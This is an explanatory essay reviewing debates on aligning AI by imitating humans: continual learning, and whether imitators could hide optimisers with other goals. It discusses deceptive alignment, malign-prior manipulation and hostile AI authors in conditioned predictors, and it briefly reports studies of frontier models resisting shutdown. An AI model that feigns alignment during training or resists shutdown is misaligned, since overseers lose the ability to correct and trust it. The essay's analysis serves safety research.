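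Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to measure, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choice of moves than weaker players did. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who does so. Players rated 1500 tend to make the same mistakes as each other. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three models.

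A low-temperature copy does worse than a faithful one when the most common choice is a mistake. If 45% of players fall into the same trap and 30% find the best move, a faithful copy avoids the trap more than half the time, but a copy at a very low temperature falls into it every time. The same can happen with conduct. If the clerk who lies to 2% of callers does so at random, a low-temperature copy will tell everyone the truth. But if she lies mainly to callers who ask about one faulty product, the copy will lie to every caller who asks about it.

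Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They stress that their results show only that a model can remove errors, and are not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Voting can't select an answer that nobody gives, so finding such solutions requires something beyond averaging, such as the amplification schemes that a later section covers.

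### Copying what someone knows, or how she learns

A bigger limit on imitation may be that people keep learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current models remember nothing from one conversation to the next. Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that imitation can't give a model this ability, even if the people being imitated have it.

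Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict another program's moves as that program learns the video game Breakout. The other program, a deep Q network, starts by playing at random and improves over a million steps because an algorithm keeps adjusting its weights. The transformer then plays the game itself with its weights frozen. Byrnes expects it to play about as well as the best play in its training data, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves as the deep Q network would. To do that, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights without changing its own.

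An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it by searching all possible programs for the one that generated the moves. A transformer can only find the best approximation its fixed computation allows. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that appears in the model's training data. He doesn't think it can imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a completely new field.

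Commenters objected that a model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with everything that depends on linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. He predicts that the model will not be able to extend the subject. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, a reader must already understand matrices, and the model has to work all this out again for each token, within a fixed number of layers. It would understand its own notes no better than the textbook. A student with the same book would be able to extend the subject after weeks or months, because her brain changes as she reads.

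One commenter answered that a model might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, so that each new token starts from a better summary. This commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thought larger ones might pass. Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment. Another commenter objected that the limit comes from transformers rather than imitation, since a network with $D$ layers can carry out only about $D$ steps of learning in one pass, however it was trained. That seems right, and it narrows the conclusion, because an imitator with a different design might escape the limit.

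### AlphaZero and the next thousand points

The dispute bears directly on Wyeth's plan to align AI by copying a person faithfully. In a comment on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Byrnes told him that the plan would give up the main thing that makes people capable. If no human had ever played Go, nobody could build a Go program by imitating human players. AlphaZero would be unaffected, because DeepMind trained it by having it play against itself.

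Wyeth answered that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too. Byrnes replied that the same argument would apply to AlphaZero. He proposed training AlphaZero at chess until it reaches a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and showing a transformer every stage of its progress from beginner onward. The transformer would then be frozen and tested to see whether it can continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human. Byrnes said that copying AlphaZero at one moment is easy, but he felt very strongly that copying the improvement would fail.

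Wyeth thought that future imitation learners could do it if they could use a simulated board and play about as many games as AlphaZero does. Another commenter, gwern, sketched how a language model might write out board positions and estimates of who is winning, look several moves ahead in text, and correct the estimates. The model would then train on the corrections. Byrnes didn't particularly disagree with the sketch. He argued that something has to update the weights, and that gwern's scheme includes such a step.

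The argument that imitation is safe no longer applies to a model once something other than imitation updates its weights. Byrnes gave the example of an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then learns from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind to them. Byrnes therefore thinks Wyeth must choose between a safe imitator that doesn't learn and a learner whose safety needs a separate argument.

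Wyeth rejected the choice. He wanted a system that is trained only by imitation but imitates people over much longer periods, including how they learn. While running, it would update itself by a method learned in training, perhaps by changing its own weights. He agreed that learning from the prompt alone would probably not be enough, but thought modest additions, such as occasional further training on a model's own reasoning, might be.

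Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if designers could first write down a family of learning algorithms that included the human one, so that imitation only had to pick it out. But he noted that in practice even ambitious searches over learning algorithms cover only about 100 bits of choices, a tiny fraction of the information in the source code of one such algorithm. He also asked Wyeth why, if this could work, they shouldn't just make a million copies of Joe and run them at 100 times human speed. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for a thousand years, and that the right answer isn't clear because no human has lived that long.

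Byrnes has the better case about current systems, because his argument depends only on the fact that they don't learn in a lasting way, while Wyeth's imitator needs a method for such learning that nobody has yet supplied. But neither has shown what future systems could do, and much of their disagreement is about whether a system still counts as an imitator if it learns from watching people how to update itself.

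The experimental evidence is thin. Some papers claim to have trained networks to imitate another program's learning, but Byrnes objects that these papers don't separate learning *how to learn* from learning what the teacher worked out. If a man watches a friend take an hour to find a video game boss's weak point and then beats the boss in five minutes, he has copied her discovery, not her ability to make discoveries. A fair test would end the training data while the teacher was still improving and check whether the student overtook the teacher. One commenter cited a published graph as an example of this, then conceded that he had misread it. Another had built a small network that imitated 50 steps of a simple learning rule and kept learning up to step 100. That network did extrapolate, but on a task far simpler than learning a profession.

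*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* cites recent research as a sign that models which keep learning by changing their weights may be closer than people commonly assume. If so, the limit Byrnes describes may not constrain AI for long. But as he would point out, the further learning would come from an algorithm that keeps training the model on new data, and imitation would only have provided the starting point.

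### Learning from experience, and the scores of 2026

Some researchers think AI should go in this direction anyway. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describe a shift away from learning solely from human data. Systems would learn from their own actions and what they observe afterwards. Sutton also presented the idea in a 2025 public lecture, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*. A system that learns this way needs no human example of a good move, so human ability doesn't limit it, but it also loses the protection that an imitator has.

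Frontier models in 2026 have set record scores on tests that are too hard for almost everyone, including tests of advanced mathematics. These scores refute the idea that a system first trained to predict people can never outperform them. They don't show that prediction alone was enough, since developers also trained these models with reinforcement learning. To measure what prediction achieves by itself, researchers would have to give the same tests to the base models, both at temperature 1 and at low temperatures. Even then, a high score might come from combining many experts' knowledge or removing their random errors, and researchers would have to distinguish these from a method that no human had thought of.

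The scores also don't settle the dispute about continual learning. One commenter argued to Byrnes that models now complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours, and that a person would have to learn something while doing them. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do these tasks without learning anything new. This reply makes his claim hard to test with ordinary benchmarks, because they rarely require concepts that are new to a model trained on nearly everything written. The linear algebra experiment would be a better test, because its designers would know exactly which concepts were missing from the model's training data.

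## Could an accurate imitator contain an optimiser with other goals?

People plan ahead, as when someone books a train in March for a wedding in June after comparing her options and picking one that gets her there on time. A model that predicts her accurately will probably contain something that plans too, and several writers have worried that this planning could serve a goal other than hers or accurate prediction. The model might imitate her perfectly throughout training and behave differently later. This would be a failure of inner alignment, because the loss function itself would not be at fault.

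Cohen and Hutter's main argument for the safety of imitators applies to successful imitation, so it doesn't address this worry on its own. They spend most of their paper answering six arguments that training might produce something else. One, in which a model acts out a story about a hostile AI, is more about prompts than hidden goals. The other five are about what might be inside the imitator. Cohen and Hutter rewrote all the arguments as numbered steps, and refuting their version of an argument does not always refute the original.

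### A simpler planner than the human one

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, raised this worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). If a flexible model prefers simple explanations and learns to copy human decisions, it should end up with a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, which includes planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the model may plan towards something people don't want, which could be dangerous. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, or have wants that can be fully satisfied, and the model may learn to plan as she does but without that limit.

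Cohen first took this to mean that a model might learn how people plan before it learns what they want. He didn't think human-like planning for roughly human goals would look like taking over the world. Krueger replied that he was worried about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler than human planning. The instruction "do whatever best achieves $g$" is short, while a description of how a particular person pursues $g$ has to include their habits and blind spots.

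Cohen answered that the recordings would rule this out. A planner that was good enough would, for most goals, take over the world or do something similarly drastic. Nobody in the recordings does that, so a learner that weighs hypotheses by how well they predict will drop every hypothesis of this kind. To see how quickly, suppose that describing human limits takes $k$ extra bits, and that the human-like hypothesis gives each recorded action a probability that is higher by $d$ bits on average. After $n$ actions, the odds in favour of the superhuman planner are roughly

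$$2^{\,k-nd}.$$

With $k=10{,}000$ and $d=0.01$, the odds are even after a million actions, and every further hundred actions halves them. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so a preference for simplicity can't make up for even a slightly worse fit.

Cohen and Hutter also consider a model that plans optimally only in a few contexts where the recorded people happened to choose optimally. They think this would be a "curiously cumbersome" account of the whole dataset, because it needs one rule for most situations and another for the exceptions. They expect an advanced learner to correct a wrong explanation that is only a small edit away from the right one.

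This works well against superhuman planning, since no one plans optimally and $d$ is clearly above zero. It works less well against Krueger's own example, in which two planners have equal, human-level skill, but one looks forty years ahead and the other has no limit. In the recorded life of an office worker, both might answer their email and stay out of prison. If they behave the same way in every recorded situation, $d$ is zero and the shorter description, which omits the limit, wins. A planner with human skill is less alarming than a superhuman one, but the missing limit might matter a great deal if someone gave the model more power than the office worker ever had.

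Krueger called Cohen's reply "a very good argument" but said he was imagining a deep network, which doesn't weigh every hypothesis from the start. He pictured its learning as a series of sudden insights with something like memorisation in between. The network might first discover planning in general, and then plan without human limits until it learned that people plan with particular heuristics and restrictions.

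Cohen and Hutter's remark about small edits is about the end result of training, so it doesn't rule out such a stage. But during ordinary training, a network's outputs only go to a program that scores them, so the stage is dangerous mainly if someone lets the half-trained network act, as DAgger does, or if the planner can stop training from removing it. Krueger was quite uncertain how much the problem mattered. He granted that mistakes in copying a person may be fairly harmless, and that designers could restrict the model to kinds of program that don't plan.

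### The part that directs attention

An older argument comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). As Cohen and Hutter restate it, good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about. For example, a model predicting a witness statement may gain more from working out what the witness could see than from studying her grammar. Some part of the model has to make these choices, with the goal of predicting accurately. Controlling humanity and all its resources would make most goals easier to achieve, and this part of the model will notice that and try to take control.

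Cohen and Hutter object that the step about "most goals" is most plausible for long-term goals, while accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. Their main objection is that this part of the model should come to believe that its choices change the calculation in progress and have no other effects that matter. It could instead believe that its choices also change a physical computer on Earth, and through it the outside world. But engineers build computers so that calculations don't affect their surroundings, so both beliefs fit everything that has happened so far, and the first should be favoured because it is simpler. A part of the model that held this belief would have no reason to look for ways to affect the world, and so would never discover any.

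Cohen and Hutter argue that the complicated account needs extra information even if a model that predicts people well already knows about computers, perhaps including the one it runs on. Knowing about Earth includes knowing what that computer actually does, but choosing also requires knowing what would happen under the options not taken. This needs an extra rule, which physics doesn't supply, connecting each possible choice to the state of one particular machine.

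That is a good reason to doubt that the complicated belief would arise by accident. But Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how long the extra rule is, and it could be short for a model that already contains a lot of information about data centres. Their answer also assumes that the choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation. This is true of a network that predicts stored text, but not of one trained by letting it browse the web or run programs, because the simple account would fail to explain the inputs that network receives.

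### A planning routine and its inputs

In 2023, Yudkowsky argued more briefly on Twitter that a system which can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (working out which steps lead to a goal) must have that ability "somewhere inside". In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, this part of the system will also probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to control people, and will do so.

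They reply that predicting people requires only the kind of planning people do, which they describe as a bit lazy but pretty good. They also think the argument contains a more basic mistake. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what each action does, and returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. The routine will put a list of keystrokes in the computer's memory, but no email goes out unless something else carries out the plan. The routine's output would have a direct effect if its task were to plan which values to write into that memory. But the people the model imitates never face that task, so imitating them doesn't require the model to set it.

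This answer succeeds against the argument as they state it. But Yudkowsky's sentence claims only that the ability is there, which they don't dispute for ordinary human planning. The remaining risk is that further training will put the ability to another use. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) expect a model that predicts people well to contain the machinery for long-term planning, because people plan for the long term. They think training, especially reinforcement learning, might repurpose this machinery relatively easily.

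### Programs with inhabitants

Christiano's 2016 argument, the strangest, concerns an ideal predictor that uses a universal prior, which gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$. The predictor keeps the programs that reproduce the data so far and averages their predictions of what comes next, using these weights.

Suppose the data come from a camera. A straightforward program can predict them by simulating our universe and specifying where in it the camera is. The laws of physics may take few bits to specify, but it takes many to pick out Earth from all the planets, and many more to pick out one sensor. Christiano thinks this leaves room for a rival program.

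1. A very short program simulates some other universe with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves there.
2. The inhabitants discover how simple their universe is. They realise that anyone using a universal prior will give it some weight, so what they do can affect that person's predictions.
3. They guess which parts of their universe a short program would be likely to read out, and use those parts to broadcast data of the kind that such a predictor might be trying to match.
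4. Some of these broadcasts match our camera by luck, and the predictor comes to trust the program.
5. The inhabitants then broadcast a well-timed mistake that serves their interests in our world.

An imitator's data would be human actions, and the mistake might be an action that leads to the construction of an AI working for the inhabitants. Only a small fraction of civilisations need to attempt this. If one in a thousand does, the weight of these programs falls by only about 10 bits. Christiano thought it plausible that programs of this kind start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits.

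Cohen and Hutter reply that if the inhabitants choose what to broadcast from some collection of important data streams, a program without inhabitants could draw from that collection directly. Let $s$ be the number of bits needed to pick our camera's stream out of the collection.

| How the program explains the data | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| It simulates our universe and locates the camera | $W+c$ |
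| It draws directly from the important streams | $D+s$ |
| It simulates inhabitants who draw from those streams | $B+s$ |

The direct program shares the advantage that the inhabitants were supposed to have, which is that $s$ is much smaller than $c$ because they ignore all the places where nothing important happens. It also never makes a deliberate mistake. The dispute is therefore about whether $D$ is smaller than $B$. If it is smaller by 20 bits, the direct program has about a million times the weight of the manipulative one. Cohen and Hutter add that if the manipulative explanation were the simplest, we should believe that something similar was feeding us our own experiences.

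Christiano defended the opposite view in an exchange with Cohen. He expects that specifying the important streams directly would take far more bits than describing a universe whose inhabitants work out the predictor's prior, because direct specification means describing that prior inside itself. Cohen thought that inhabitants who have to evolve and build computers would face much the same overhead. Neither has calculated $B$ or $D$, and the answer may depend on the programming language.

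They also disagreed about whether the inhabitants could carry out the plan. Cohen pointed out that nothing inside a simulated universe shows which parts of it the program reads out, so its inhabitants could only guess. Christiano replied that they could use many possible channels at once. He supposed that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of the rules for reading out data would pick a particular camera on Earth, while $2^{-600}$ would pick the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. With these invented numbers, $2^{400}$ times as many rules would pick those events as would pick the camera, which illustrates why he thinks the program would be more likely to read out data a civilisation had deliberately controlled.

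A later post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so the inhabitants can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. One commenter replies that the inhabitants only need to understand the prior well enough to influence it, and that some methods of solving a problem are often far more efficient than others.

Whoever is right about the ideal predictor, no real network has enough computing power to simulate a universe until life evolves in it and masters physics. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano thinks only that his argument may be correct for the systems people will build. For the argument to apply to a real network, the network would need a shortcut, such as merely assigning some probability to its data coming from someone trying to manipulate it.

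### Waiting for training to end

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a danger called deceptive alignment. A trained network might contain a part that has its own goal and understands that it is in training. This part would behave well so that training won't change it, then pursue its goal after deployment.

Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning and that it claims only that deception could happen. They make two objections to the version of the argument for imitators. The first is that the deceptive part would have to know that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after deployment affect the world. They argue that a part which exists because it helps predict the next action doesn't need to imagine a world that continues after the next update,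 or even to have a belief about what "it" is.

This seems too strong for a model trained on the internet, which contains many descriptions of how people train such models. Hubinger and Jermyn's team suggest that knowledge of its own situation could help a model account for how people selected the training text, predict papers about machine learning, or predict what AI companies will do. A commenter, Jacob Pfau, expected the benefit to grow as developers clean their datasets more thoroughly. Hubinger agreed that this knowledge is relevant to text prediction, but thought it matters less there than when a model acts in the world. Still, a network that can describe how language models are trained doesn't necessarily use that description to choose its outputs.

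Cohen and Hutter also object that the deceptive part of a network should not survive training. To predict well, a deceptive network must contain another part that works out what a human would do. During training, the only useful thing the deceptive part can do is approve this imitation. "A rock could do that", they write. Training should therefore replace the deceptive part with a constant "yes", or reuse its parameters for something that improves predictions.

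How strong is this pressure? In a simplified version, let $h$ be the probability that the imitation gives to what the person really did, and $r$ the lower probability given by whatever the deceptive part would do instead. If it approves the imitation with weight $g$, the network's loss is $-\ln\big(gh+(1-g)r\big)$. Suppose that $g$ is a standard S-shaped function of some internal signal $z$, so that $dg/dz=g(1-g)$. Then

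$$\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z}\right| \;=\; \frac{(h-r)\,g(1-g)}{gh+(1-g)r}\;\le\; 1-g.$$

Once the deceptive part approves the imitation 99.9% of the time, the slope is at most 0.001. The update also makes it approve more firmly on training examples, which does little to change its behaviour on inputs it classifies as coming from deployment. So the loss by itself may remove the deceptive part very slowly. Better reasons to expect its removal are that other uses of the same parameters would lower the loss, and that developers often penalise large parameters.

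The imitating and deceptive parts might also share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If it then trains only on pictures, its ability to recognise artists will decay as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. They expect an unused capacity for deception to decay in the same way. They don't claim that any of this is conclusive, and they trust this argument less than their others because it depends on how the network is built. But it shifts the burden of proof, because the 2019 paper doesn't show that an imitator could keep its deceptive part intact through long training.

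### Which produces which?

In an online debate about Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky, a commenter distinguished two ways a model might both imitate and optimise. It may plan because it imitates people who plan, or it may imitate people because doing so serves some goal of its own. An actor and a spy who both play a general convincingly might order the same attack, the actor because a general would and the spy because keeping his cover helps his mission.

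The commenter expected most real cases to be messier than this but thought existing language models looked much more like the actor. It was easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by giving them text whose continuation depended on the solution, like Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors. The commenter saw each stronger system that still fits this pattern as weak evidence that any change to the other pattern will come later than expected. A base model would now test this more cleanly than a frontier model.

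Another commenter argued that the order should eventually reverse. A human brain takes many bits to describe, so a program that just contains a model of one starts with a low weight. A cleverer program could save bits by working out facts about brains from everything else it knows, such as how they evolved. The commenter's theories of agency imply that nobody can fully separate reasoning this well from having goals. If so, the shorter program would be an agent that predicts people for its own reasons. The reversal would come before any AI could learn much about brains this indirectly, but the commenter couldn't name a concrete milestone. The argument resembles Christiano's, but it is bounded and doesn't require simulating a universe. Its weak point is the step from good reasoning to goals, for which the commenter offered theory but no experimental evidence.

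A third participant thought running time might matter more than length. Gradient descent is a short program, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. There may be many short programs that learn better than gradient descent, but few fast enough to fit inside a network. The reply was that ordinary training doesn't reward speed among programs that do fit, and that the usual penalties on parameters act more like a preference for short programs.

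A model's behaviour on its training data can't show which order is correct, because both kinds of model imitate well there. Researchers could remove all examples of people planning in some field from the training text. If a model's planning comes from imitation, it should then plan worse in that field. Researchers could also look for situations where the model stops imitating because imitation no longer serves another goal, though a model with such a goal would keep imitating if it suspected a test. Some participants thought the distinction was an unnecessary complication, and that it would be clearer to ask how a model behaves on new inputs. That behaviour is what matters in the end, but predicting it requires some idea of what produces it.

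### Why prediction may be the easiest goal to instil

Hubinger, Jermyn and their colleagues take deceptive alignment seriously, but they argue that prediction has the easiest inner alignment problem they know of among approaches that might be both safe and competitive. They list nine things a language model might be internally. They discard four, such as a loose collection of heuristics, because they don't expect these to predict well enough as models become more capable. The remaining five differ in what the model tracks, which they call its "camera", and in how it turns this into an output.

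| What the model might be | What it tracks | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| An agent minimising its loss | What the training data would contain | It picks the output with the lowest loss |
| An agent maximising long-run accuracy | Prompts and correct continuations over a long period | It may accept a bad prediction now to make later ones easier |
| A deceptive agent | Its own goal, such as the number of paperclips in the world | It picks whatever serves that goal |
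| A general inductor | Every process that could have produced its data | It weighs the processes by how likely each one is |
| A predictor with a fixed source | A physical source, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | It gives the most likely next observation |

The case rests on how much each model has to store. A deceptive agent can work out what its trainers want instead of storing the training goal, which saves space if that goal is complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that knows everything about the world, since the model still needs a rule for calculating preferences from facts. In next-token prediction, by contrast, nearly all the difficulty lies in knowing about the world, and a deceptive agent needs that knowledge too. What remains is roughly "minimise the loss", which the team expects to take about as little space as the simplest long-term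 goal a deceptive agent could have. An honest predictor therefore needs little or no more space than a deceptive agent.

The camera complicates this, because a predictor also has to know how facts about the world turn into the data it sees, including in situations unlike those in training. The simplest solution may be to consider every possible source of the data, as a general inductor does. But some of those sources are simulations run by someone with an interest in the model's outputs, which brings back a form of Christiano's problem. Ruling out simulated sources takes extra information, and the team worries that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be a shorter way to produce the same good behaviour in training. However, a deceptive agent also needs a camera, to track its progress towards its goal. The team therefore suggests collecting training data in the most straightforward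 way possible, so that the honest predictor's camera is easy to describe.

Two other considerations favour prediction. A text predictor gains little from knowing its own situation, so it may complete much of its training before it can deceive anyone. The loss also depends only on the next token, so it doesn't directly reward caring about the future, which deception requires.

A predictor may still search for a program that solves some problem and end up running a hostile one. An aligned agent would try to avoid this because the result would be bad, but a pure predictor has no such reason. A predictor that manages its own computing resources might also come to treat the rest of the world as one of them, a concern close to Yudkowsky's argument about attention. The team doubts that behavioural tests could reliably rule this out. It hopes that models will naturally draw the right boundary between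 themselves and the world, or that researchers will learn to inspect models' internals well enough to check.

The comparison with other goals is convincing, because "predict this" is much simpler to specify than what people want. But the team claims only that honest prediction is about as simple as the simplest deceptive goal, so simplicity gives little reason to expect training to favour honest prediction over that goal. The idea that training favours goals with shorter descriptions is also only a guess.

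### Drives learned from people

An imitator might become dangerous even if it acquires only human goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training on human writing plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, without anyone specifying or noticing them. This view is compatible with the case against Krueger made by Cohen, a co-author of the paper, because a human wish to stay alive is very far from optimal planning. But the paper warns that human-like drives could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities.

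Bengio and his co-authors propose to avoid the problem by training a predictor to judge how likely statements are to be true, and never training it on the effects of its own deployed answers. They argue semi-formally that this design is safe. As evidence of the danger in present systems, they cite studies of deception, self-preservation and resistance to shutdown, including 2026 work on frontier models that resist shutdown when a task is unfinished. They also cite a 2026 study by Fornasiere and others as a sign that models might be able to tell when they are in training. It found that language models recognise dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If models can tell when they are in training, they may be able to form one of the beliefs that Cohen and Hutter considered unnatural.

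Most of the cited evidence on deception and shutdown comes from models that developers had tuned or trained with rewards, so it doesn't show what prediction alone produces. A better test would compare a base model with its tuned descendant in the same shutdown scenario. Even if the base model resisted, it might only be continuing the text as a frightened person would. There would be evidence of a separate goal if the base model repeatedly predicted less accurately than it could, and only when the worse prediction helped it achieve something else.

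## Can a predictive model be made to predict only trustworthy people?

A predictor with no goals of its own can still write untrustworthy text if the author it predicts is untrustworthy. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues ask whether users could choose prompts that make a powerful model predict capable people doing difficult work, and never an AI with bad intentions. For this part of their argument, they assume that training has produced a model that only predicts.

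### A prompt as an observation

They use a language model's "camera" to mean the whole process that turns events into training data. Something happens, people write about it, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a program collects and filters it. What people write depends on what happens around them, so a good predictor has to model both the writers and the world around them.

A prompt then works like a recording from this camera. The model infers what sort of world would have produced the recording and predicts what the camera would pick up next. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. The inference also depends on what information the model already has. In Hubinger's example, the model is given a report that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information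 about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one with information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

This could be very useful. A user could give the model a description of a researcher starting a project and ask for the paper she publishes a year later. To predict the paper, the model has to infer what she would discover in that year.

But the user can supply only observations, in prompts that Hubinger's team call observation conditionals. The team borrow an example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and others, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing its picture in front of the camera, the recording looks the same as before. A user can tell the model that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is there. Similarly, a user can show the model a paper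 with "solution" in its title, but can't specify that the solution works.

### Asking for a solution to alignment

The team's running example is a request for research on AI alignment. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model continued by explaining that there is no single solution. This was probably an accurate prediction, since a real article with that title would be unlikely to contain a full solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and outlined its contents.

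The second prompt produced a prediction of a paper that *claims* to solve alignment. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was the best the model could do. They used a model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions and tried each prompt only once, so the example illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

More observations can make a joke or an empty boast less likely. The user could show that the text stayed online for several days, that it didn't first appear on 1 April, and that known researchers had published detailed reviews and signed endorsements. Developers could also label every training text with its date and web address, so that a user could ask for a text from a particular website on a particular date. The developers would keep these labels accurate throughout training so that the model learns to rely on them, even if users later supply invented ones.

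A label could also carry a future date, since research from 2050 ought to be better than today's. But a model that has seen only past text may instead predict a text from today's internet that is falsely dated 2050. Hubinger and colleagues found weak evidence of this. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper excerpts as fake if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The effect was erratic, since the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it with the date 2100, and it did not flag snow in New York in July as suspicious. Training on texts in chronological order might help, because the model would then always be predicting text written later than anything it had seen.

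The researchers don't know whether it is better for the model to predict the present or the future. Predicting only the present limits the user to work that someone might plausibly do now, and a brilliant solution that appeared today would be harder to explain. Brilliant work is easier to explain if the model predicts the future, but the future may contain powerful AIs, and one of them may have written the work.

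### Who probably wrote it?

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game was almost certainly played by computers. Hubinger's team expect the same to happen with other kinds of work as AI improves. The better the text a user asks for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it, and a good predictor will take this into account.

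Suppose that, according to the model, the probability that people produce a text matching the prompt is $h$, and the probability that a misaligned AI produces one is $a$. If nobody else could have written it, the probability that the AI did is

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{text})=\frac{a}{a+h}.$$

For example, if people would produce such a text with probability one in a million and a misaligned AI with probability one in 100,000, the model should assign a 91% probability to the AI being the author. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, because the prompt conditions the model on the text existing. The table keeps the AI's probability at one in 100,000 and varies how hard the request is for people.

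| Chance that people produce the text | Chance that the AI wrote it, given that it exists |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.9% |

The observations that rule out jokes make this problem worse. Someone might easily post a fake solution, but people would struggle to produce a solution that survives months of expert review. A misaligned AI might be able to produce one that experts can't fault and still have a reason to mislead them.

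If a predictive model expects a text to be written by a misaligned AI, it will output its best guess at what that AI would write. That could be "alignment research" meant to lead its readers to build something harmful. The model can predict such an AI without having seen any text by one, just as people can imagine one without having met it. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a hostile superintelligence would do. Taking that researcher's advice would be unwise, and several hundred such people could be a serious threat.

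As early evidence that models do treat AIs as possible authors, the team cite an essay on the future of AI that GPT-3.5 wrote for them, which ended "This article was written by an AI writer." The sentence was true, but OpenAI's tuning may have made the model more likely to describe itself this way. An ordinary AI writer is also very different from a hostile superintelligence. The essay shows that a model can infer from a text that an AI wrote it, but not that the model would infer anything about the AI's motives.

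If the argument is right, careless conditioning helps only when the world is already safe. The predictions are probably fine if misaligned AIs are unlikely, but otherwise a user who asks for help may receive a prediction of what a misaligned AI would say.

### Making other authors less likely

One remedy is to describe a world in which advanced AI is harder to build. The prompt might include news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or even that some safety researchers have survived a nuclear war. The researchers in the predicted world could then work for decades without an AI to do the work for them. The team stresses that nobody should want these events to happen, and that they only need to be plausible to the model.

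An unlikely story can help if it gives people enough time. Suppose the model gives the disaster a probability of one in 1,000, and people who had decades to work afterwards would solve the problem with probability one in ten. The human explanation then has a probability of one in 10,000. Suppose the only remaining AI explanation is that a misaligned AI already exists and has faked all the evidence in the prompt, and that this has a probability of one in 100,000. The probability that an AI wrote the text then falls from 91% to 9%.

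But if the model gives the disaster a probability of one in a million, the probability of the human explanation drops to one in ten million, and the AI's share rises to 99%. These are the model's probabilities, which may differ from the user's. An AI that could fake any observation would fit every prompt equally well, so no description of the future can make it less likely. The probability that such an AI exists today therefore limits how surprising a prompt can safely be.

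Breaking the work into pieces can make each prompt less surprising. Suppose a problem has three parts, and people would have a one in 100 chance of solving each part in the time available. If a user asks about each part separately, the AI's share is about 0.1% each time. If the user instead adds each answer to the next prompt, the third answer requires all three breakthroughs together. If the parts are independent, people would have a one in a million chance of managing this, which brings the AI's share back to 91%. The team therefore prefer separate runs to long chains.

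The risk of predicting a hostile AI can accumulate over separate runs. If each run independently has a 1% chance of predicting one, 100 runs have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. The risk doesn't accumulate if the uncertainty about whether such AIs exist is only the user's and not the model's, because then either all the runs are affected or none are.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several other remedies and find problems with each.

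- Users could accept only proofs that a computer can check, but few of the things people want from AI come in that form, and a person who reads the output may still be open to manipulation.
- They could describe a world where developers use safer methods, but they would need to know which methods are safe.
- They could ask the model which prompts to use. This is a more modest request than a full solution, so a human author is more plausible, but they would still need to trust the answer.
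- Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns that its camera never records an AI. If some AI text gets through, the model may not learn this rule. A superintelligent AI could also persuade people to write what it wants.

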